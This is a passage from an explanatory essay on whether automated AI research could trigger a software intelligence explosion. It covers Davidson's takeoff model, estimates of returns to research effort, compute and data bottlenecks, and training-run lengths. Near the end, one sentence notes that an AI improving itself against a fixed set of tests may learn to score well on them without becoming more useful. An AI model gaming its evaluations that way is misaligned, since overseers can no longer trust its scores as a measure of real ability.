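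This matters for one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier. He reasons that a wide gap lets weaker AI systems start helping with research sooner. The critic replied that in the real world, whatever slows takeoff might also delay AGI. For example, investment could fall if companies struggle to use AI for anything beyond simple tasks. Davidson's conclusion depends on changing one input while holding the others fixed, so it is much less secure than the general point that partial automation speeds up research.

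### What had happened by 2026

Nobody has yet built AGI in Davidson's sense, so the date of 2043 could still be right. But the inputs have grown much faster than he or Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, compares their forecasts with data that Epoch AI collected for 2020 to 2025. Davidson and Cotra had expected the effective compute in the largest training runs to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute rose 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. Over five years, that growth produces more than 200 times as much effective compute as the forecast rate would have.

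The forecasts for spending and chip prices were fairly close. The main error was the forecast that algorithms would improve by only about 30 per cent a year, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's result for AlexNet, then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers could not work on it directly, as they could on a simple test. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The true rate is still uncertain and published estimates vary widely, but almost all of them are above 30 per cent.

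A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Davidson's requirement for AGI is 11.5 orders of magnitude above the largest run he knew of, which used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, reaching that requirement takes about 21 years. At 10.7-fold a year it takes about 11, which puts AGI around 2034 even if AI gives no help with research. The gap of four orders of magnitude takes about four years to cross at the faster rate, instead of eight.

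The essay also describes a 2025 recalculation by John Crox, who put newer figures into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. Faster growth alone moved the model's central date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. If so, AGI should need far less compute than Davidson thought, about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That share was very hard to measure, and the date depends heavily on it. Davidson's own results moved in the same way when he repeated his simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, which gave a median date of late 2033 and a median takeoff of 1.7 years.

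Investment has also grown faster than the model predicted. In 2023 Davidson estimated yearly investment in AI software and hardware at tens of billions of dollars and expected the wake-up only in the 2030s. Epoch AI (2026) reported that by January 2026 AI companies' revenues had reached tens of billions of dollars a year and some individual data centres cost tens of billions to build. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had projected that by 2026 ten models would have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is over 30 times the compute of the largest training run in Davidson's report.

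Forecasters have since looked for better evidence of how much compute AGI needs than comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that updated versions of Davidson's model put AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group's own model estimates the compute needed by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. This replaces a guess about biology with measurements of AI systems, but forecasters still have to guess how long a horizon would be enough for AGI.

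The faster growth up to 2025 came mainly from human researchers and larger budgets. Cotra and Davidson were therefore too cautious about the inputs, but this growth provides little evidence about the feedback that Davidson added, because that feedback becomes strong only when AI does a large share of the research.

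## When can better software alone keep AI progress accelerating?

In Davidson's simulations, progress accelerated partly because the world kept making more and better chips. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips. Better software would let those chips do more research, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress could speed up or slow down.

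Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gives a simple example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and an endless series of them would take eight months in total. Progress accelerates only if the factor is below two. At exactly two, every doubling takes two months.

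### The growth equation

Economists describe these effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model technology in general:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency and R is the amount of research going on at a given moment. (In Davidson's formula, R was the total so far.) The constant δ sets the overall pace. As in Davidson's model, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

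(1/A) dA/dt = δ R^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless R rises too. At present R rises mainly because companies hire more people. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises because A does. Software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R = kA, where the constant k depends on the number of chips. The growth rate becomes

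(1/A) dA/dt = δ k^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement in software raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ is 1 and r is 1.5, β is 0.67 and each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the one before. With λ still at 1, if r is 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the one before.

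| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| r = 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months | 20 months |

If r stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 58 months. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point, and it would reach zero at the best software the chips could run. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for this limit to be only just above the first AI systems able to do all AI research. They expect training such systems to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains.

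Even if r is below 1, progress can be very fast for a while. Eth and Davidson imagine a huge automated workforce cutting the first doubling of software efficiency to one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a bit under a year. By their rough estimate, that is similar to what the leading AI systems now gain in a year from software, chips and spending together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

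The step R = kA is easiest to defend when A measures how efficiently a model runs. If researchers instead use better software to train a more capable model, the chips don't run more copies. The equation then holds only if the new model's extra ability is equivalent to a proportional number of extra researchers. Chan and colleagues make this assumption but call it potentially questionable.

### Estimating r from past research

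Analysts apply the same equation to human research, which lets them estimate r from the past. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, because the growth rate depends on one divided by the other. It follows that

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

When research effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate. So r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

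Eth and Davidson apply the formula to algorithms of all kinds. On problems with large amounts of data, the median type of algorithm became about 28 per cent more efficient each year. The numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year, so r is about 4. Eth and Davidson put little trust in this figure.

Simple division gives only a rough answer, because progress is uneven. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the example of Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. They propose statistical models that allow for random variation and sudden jumps, and they estimate r for computer chess at 0.83. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r for three areas of AI research, measuring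 research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. The table gives the main estimates, several of which Tadepalli collected.

| Source | What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, citing Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson, overall judgement | AI software, with compute still growing | None given | 1 to 4 |
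| Eth and Davidson, overall judgement | AI software, with chips fixed | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, judged from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Of the ranges estimated from data, only the one for language models, the most relevant field, is entirely above 1.

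Researchers can't easily tell whose work to count as research effort. For chess, they could count only the people working on the few best programs or everyone working on game-playing programs. In a young field, the smaller group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower r. Erdil and colleagues also found that often no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. Research does help, so this suggests that the historical data contain little information about λ, and therefore about r.

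### Growing compute and other sources of error

The main objection to these estimates is that compute was growing quickly in the years they cover. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay fixed, and r could be much lower for two reasons.

The first is that compute is itself an input to research, because researchers use it for experiments. Ho and Whitfill tried counting it. They gave compute spending, which grew 3.7-fold a year, a weight of two thirds, and the number of researchers a weight of one third. In log points a year, research input then grew by

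0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

instead of about 0.86 for researchers alone. If efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year, Tadepalli's average of several estimates, r falls from 1.07 to 0.80. With chips fixed, the larger part of this input would stop growing, unless better software made each experiment cheaper.

The second reason is that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries. The transformer, for example, saved far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Tadepalli calculates from the work of Gundlach and colleagues that improvements that help equally at every scale contributed only 0.09 log points a year. If those were the only ones left once compute stopped growing, r would be about 0.1. That is too pessimistic, because researchers with a fixed but very large stock of chips could keep looking for methods that help at that scale,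 though nobody knows how many remain. Eth and Davidson lowered their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware, but the size of the cut is a guess.

Other errors may make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates measure only how efficiently developers carry out the first, largest stage of training. They leave out later training and better software around the model, whose gains multiply with those from the first stage. They also leave out most new abilities. Eth and Davidson think each of these two omissions could plausibly double r, and their range of 1 to 4 already allows for both. Chan and colleagues add that a more capable model could be worth more than a proportional increase in the workforce, because extra workers may not make up for lower ability.

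The equation itself may also not hold. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested it on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, far more slowly than software would in an explosion. It also implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in a finite time, even though some problems have to be solved one after another.

Some of these errors raise the estimate of r and others lower it, and nobody has measured any of them well. The evidence is compatible with an r comfortably above 1 or well below it. The sooner AI takes over AI research, the more likely r is to still be above 1 at that point, because r should fall as software approaches its limits.

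### Tasks that only humans can do

In the growth equation, R is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that by this logic some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability, written α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute, so it includes a model getting better at a task it could already do. Humans do the tasks AI can't do, and the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed.

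If efficiency improves without limit but capability does not, the human tasks hold everything back, as they do in Davidson's model. With L human researchers, the amount of research can never exceed

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6, slightly below Davidson's 3. If AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour multiplies the amount of research by only about 62. At 90 per cent the ceiling is about 370. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over human tasks quickly enough to raise this ceiling.

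Greater capability without greater efficiency also can't keep progress accelerating, because the same chips have to be shared among more tasks, leaving less AI labour for each. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. Even if AI can do every task, the company can at most double its research. To go further with the same chips, it has to run AI researchers more efficiently.

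A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two returns above 1. The efficiency return is the r of the growth equation, applied to the cost of running a model. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year and the staff of leading AI companies by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, so

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep progress from slowing.

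The capability return is how many times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. To estimate it, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly the human share of tasks is shrinking, which nobody has measured directly. The estimate starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown by 1.93 log points a year, and credits 46 per cent of that growth to software. It then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to work out how much research lies beyond a given horizon. Among the longer tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. The result is

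capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs. The exponent of 1.31 comes from just 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours, whereas many research projects take months. If Tadepalli includes every task longer than an hour, the exponent drops to 0.52. That would lower the capability return to about 1.4, which is still above 1.

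To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress explodes | 49 per cent |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37 per cent |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7 per cent |
| Neither above 1 | 7 per cent |

The 49 per cent depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, which comes from past AI development, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and a shortage of it might prevent an explosion. If AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to research, the model counts this only as a gain in efficiency on that task, although other forecasters expect it to drive an explosion. And because some tasks always remain for humans, the model can't describe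 what would happen after full automation.

Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the more likely limit. The efficiency return was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the draws. Progress never exploded in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent.

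The central estimate of 1.07 is so close to 1 that the choice of data determines the result. Of the four sources behind the average rate of 0.92, the falling price of running models best matches what the model requires. Using that source alone gives a rate of 1.17 log points a year and an efficiency return of about 1.4. But it covers a small number of open models from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff growth figure covers the period since late 2022.

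### How fast progress could become

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if r stayed at the levels that Ho and Whitfill found. Averaged over the three areas of research, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double

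log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times

which makes software about 360 times as efficient. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of the present pace. They round the number of doublings up to nine and add up the series:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

So progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

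The calculation is cautious in starting from today's pace, even though millions of AI researchers would already be at work. But it is otherwise generous, because it assumes that neither compute nor data runs short, and because the plausible range of r for two of the three areas extends well below 1, where progress would slow down.

The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. The speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, so if both were half as large, r would be the same but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Starting from a doubling time of nine months, which is closer to Tadepalli's average, would double the time in either case.

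Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress an explosion would pack into a short time. Their model also includes an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and it lets r fall as software nears its limits. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten at about 20 per cent. A year of progress here means what AI has recently gained in a year from software and compute together, although the explosion would have to match it with software alone.

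Davidson and Houlden illustrate such gains with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A millionfold gain in efficiency might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and also much more capable. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, would then have 30 million superintelligent AIs, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its specific numbers.

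### The shapes that growth can take

Whenever r is above 1, the growth equation makes A infinite at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result partly reflects the equation economists chose. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Growth might take this form if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to log A because they learned from one another.

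A more important reason is that AI systems improve in rounds. Developers have to build each new system before it can help with the next, but the growth equation treats every improvement as taking effect immediately. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the noise gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them.

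If rounds of AI research can't become shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit in before any given date, so A stays finite no matter how much each round adds. A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AIs design faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years.

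Few if any researchers expect anything to become literally infinite. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might instead pass through these phases:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a roughly exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. If each one still improves AI by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before.
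4. AI approaches some limit and progress levels off.

The third phase could still be extremely fast. If each round takes a month and doubles software efficiency, software becomes 4,096 (2^12) times as efficient in a year. But a minimum round length would make it harder for progress to keep accelerating. By the end of Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks, while a large training run can now take three months or more. AI researchers would have to make those runs much shorter or find most of their improvements without them.

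Early measurements of an explosion could not show for certain which of these shapes it would follow. If AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would never reach infinity, though it might seem to be heading there in those first three months.

Whether progress counts as accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard player rating. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord concludes that returns above the threshold over a limited period are some evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, because returns may change as AI improves.

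## Could computing power, data or time hold automated research back?

Researchers have to test their ideas, because nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a new network design or a new way of filtering text will improve a large model. Each test takes time and uses chips, which millions of AI researchers would have to share. The growth equation leaves out this testing and counts only the researchers' thinking, so it implies that a company that runs more AI researchers gets more research, even if it lacks the chips to test their ideas.

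Careful planning would let researchers learn more from the same chips, but only up to a point. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that ideas will keep getting harder to find even after AI researchers have learned to get as much as possible from each experiment. They expect each new idea to take more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

### How labour and compute combine

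The strength of this objection depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Davidson's model used a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula to combine many research tasks, and economists use the same kind of formula to combine labour with compute. If L is research labour, human or AI, and K is experimental compute, effective research is

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

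The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, so that F is also 1. Labour then rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5 both kinds of exponent in the formula equal −1, and

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2

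Multiplying labour by 1,000 only doubles the amount of research. At σ = 1, F is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. As σ approaches 0, F approaches the smaller of the two inputs, which is 1, so the extra labour adds nothing.

When σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With equal weights, research then cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level.

| σ | Research with 1,000 times the labour | Research with unlimited labour |
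|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 330 | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, AI labour can eventually substitute for the missing compute, and progress keeps accelerating as long as the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1/(1−γ), where γ is compute's weight. Ho and Whitfill put γ at about two thirds, which raises the threshold to 3, but their central estimate of r for language models is only 1.89.

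If σ is below 1, progress can speed up for a while, but the ceiling on research eventually stops the acceleration. It can continue only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### What companies' spending suggests

No company has yet multiplied its research labour a thousandfold, so Whitfill and Wu try to infer σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Companies should have switched heavily to compute if it can easily replace labour, but the price change should have made little difference if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

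For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the CES formula implies

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K/H is research compute per employee, w the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company that responds by using six times as much compute per employee has a σ of about 2.6, since 2^2.6 is about 6. One that uses only 41 per cent more has a σ of 0.5.

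Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, compute and labour would be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

They also tried a version in which raw compute is the wrong thing to count. As the best models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. This version replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

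E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000.

The price of a frontier-scale experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of a frontier training run. Each FLOP got cheaper, but frontier runs grew so quickly that this price rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more frontier-scale experiments.

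The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether it is counted in FLOP or in frontier-scale experiments. Companies bought more FLOP as the price fell, but they also kept paying for frontier-scale experiments as those became more expensive.

The data are too limited to decide between the two. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using.

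The weakest figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio, although the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over time.

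The assumption most weakens the version with frontier-scale experiments, because it fixes the number of those experiments at the same value for every company in every year, leaving no variation in one of the two inputs. The fitted equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in research compute per employee. This is unsurprising, because research compute is training compute divided by three, and training compute is also one of the explanatory variables.

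Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with other samples and measures and describe the results as qualitatively similar. But one change in how they calculated the price of compute lowered the estimate for raw compute from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both helped write, calls their findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude only that an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that nobody knows whether that is the case.

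### The dispute over experiments

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson sets out the case for a compute bottleneck and then answers it. He quotes an Epoch AI post, which pointed out that labour and capital are complements in much of the economy. One estimate puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, at 0.7 in US manufacturing. Epoch AI thought that a value this low in AI research would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Economic estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and compute are weighted equally, this range implies that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by between 2 and 100 times.

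Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. They typically come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

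Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, run them on a smaller scale, stop failures early and optimise every part of the software, and he can't believe that all this would make progress less than ten times faster. His judgement is informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the ceiling is low.

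A more precise reply is that experiments need less compute as software improves. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Better software then increases both inputs to the CES formula, K and L. Doubling them together doubles F whatever the value of σ, so the ceiling disappears and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1.

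Sceptics answer that researchers care about models near the frontier, which advances as methods improve. A method that makes experiments twice as efficient does the same for the largest training run, so the number of near-frontier experiments researchers can run stays the same.

Davidson objects that this argument does not fit the record of the previous ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ near 0. It is weaker evidence about a future with a fixed stock of chips, because growing training runs also made possible improvements that only work at large scale, and these may have hidden the effect of having fewer experiments.

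Much therefore depends on how well small runs predict large ones. The scaling laws show that small runs can predict a good deal, but they can also mislead, as they did when Kaplan and colleagues gave mistaken advice on model size. AI researchers might become much better at this extrapolation, which would raise x and let a fixed stock of chips yield more and more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, and nobody has measured how it has changed.

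Davidson's last reply is that some ways of improving AI need few large experiments. Developers can improve the software around a model, for example, or collect data from its use. In a CES formula with σ below 1, the scarcest input limits output, but he thinks AI research can advance by any one of several routes. He adds that σ tends to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses find new ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. This usually takes years, but fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

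Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.833 and 1, so compute is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. The formula suggests that the difference between these two values would matter fairly soon. With ten times the labour, research rises 2.8-fold at σ = 0.833 and 3.2-fold at σ = 1. With a thousand times the labour, it rises 10-fold and 32-fold, and with 100,000 times, 20-fold and 316-fold. He tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

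His replies show that the estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research, but they do not establish that σ is high, because most of them depend on what he expects very capable AI researchers to find.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argue that analysts have learned most of what they can from theory and historical data, and would now learn more from experiments. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group improves the software. If groups with little compute do nearly as well as those with more, compute is less of a bottleneck than sceptics believe.

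*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests randomly varying the amount of labour as well. This would be expensive with human researchers, so labs could use AI agents instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Asking managers about a doubling of labour would reveal little about σ, though, because they couldn't tell the possible results apart. With equal weights and fixed compute, twice the labour raises research by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5, by 41 per cent at σ = 1 and by 47 per cent at σ = 2.58. With a hundred times the labour, the increases are twofold, tenfold and 35-fold. A lab can test an increase in labour that large by running more AI agents, though not by hiring more people.

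The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is one possible setting for comparing human researchers with AI agents. METR (2026) used it to estimate the returns to human effort and found that each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in labour. METR aims to estimate the same returns for AI agents, counting the cost of their tokens and experiments, and to find the budget at which humans become better value.

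Experiments on small models can't show whether an improvement will matter at the frontier, so Ho and Whitfill propose taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them at larger and larger sizes. If the gains usually persist as size increases, researchers need few frontier-scale experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic result matters much less. But the final test requires a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

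### Running out of data

Automated researchers could also run short of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule implies that training text should grow with the square root of training compute. When compute grows 4.5-fold a year, developers need about twice as much text every year, but the supply of human-written text does not grow that quickly. Chan and colleagues, citing Pablo Villalobos and colleagues' *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028.

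This shortage of text matters less in a software intelligence explosion than in ordinary scaling. If the supply of chips is fixed, training compute stops growing, and by the same rule so does the amount of text a training run needs. Automated researchers would have to get more out of each token or find better tokens.

It is unclear whether they could do this by improving algorithms alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress in language models has made existing data go further, so data need not become a bottleneck. It also cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Patel and Han found that better data saved more compute than better training recipes, at least in small models, which supports Millidge's view. Ho and Whitfill say that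 if he is right, an explosion could be less likely, and they suggest controlled experiments to measure how much of the gain comes from data.

Some improvements in data would be hard to repeat. Filtering bad text out of a web collection, for instance, probably gives a one-time gain. Developers can more easily keep expanding the material for later stages of training, such as automatically scored practice tasks, and AI systems could help design it.

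Human examples are also limited because people may be unable to demonstrate work that is beyond them, so an AI that learned only by imitation might not get far past human level. Developers have begun to avoid this problem in mathematics and programming by letting models produce their own training data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. AlphaGo Zero learned similarly, by playing against itself.

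AI research suits this method fairly well, but checking a new training program means running an experiment. Learning from these checks gets around the shortage of human data but requires more compute, which has to come from the same fixed stock of chips.

Even within AI research, some results are much easier to check than others. A faster way of running a finished model shows its worth almost immediately, whereas a new network design may need an expensive training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how such unevenness could end an acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them 1,000 times more efficient and the other no better, the total cost falls only from 1 to

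0.5/1,000 + 0.5 = 0.5005

and training becomes about twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Progress could therefore come in spurts, each of which stalls until AI learns to improve the part that is holding back the rest.

The method may work less well outside AI research, because laboratory results can be slow and expensive to get and many kinds of work have no clear measure of success. An AI that improves itself against a fixed set of tests may also learn to do well on those tests without becoming more useful elsewhere.

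This raises the possibility of a narrow explosion. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help improve AI software, so those could accelerate while AI's usefulness in medicine or business grows at an ordinary pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this as more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities. It also describes how a narrow explosion could become a broad one. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help them in subjects where data are scarce.

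### Waiting for training runs

Training takes time even when chips and data are plentiful. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would last about nine months, because longer runs would not be worthwhile.

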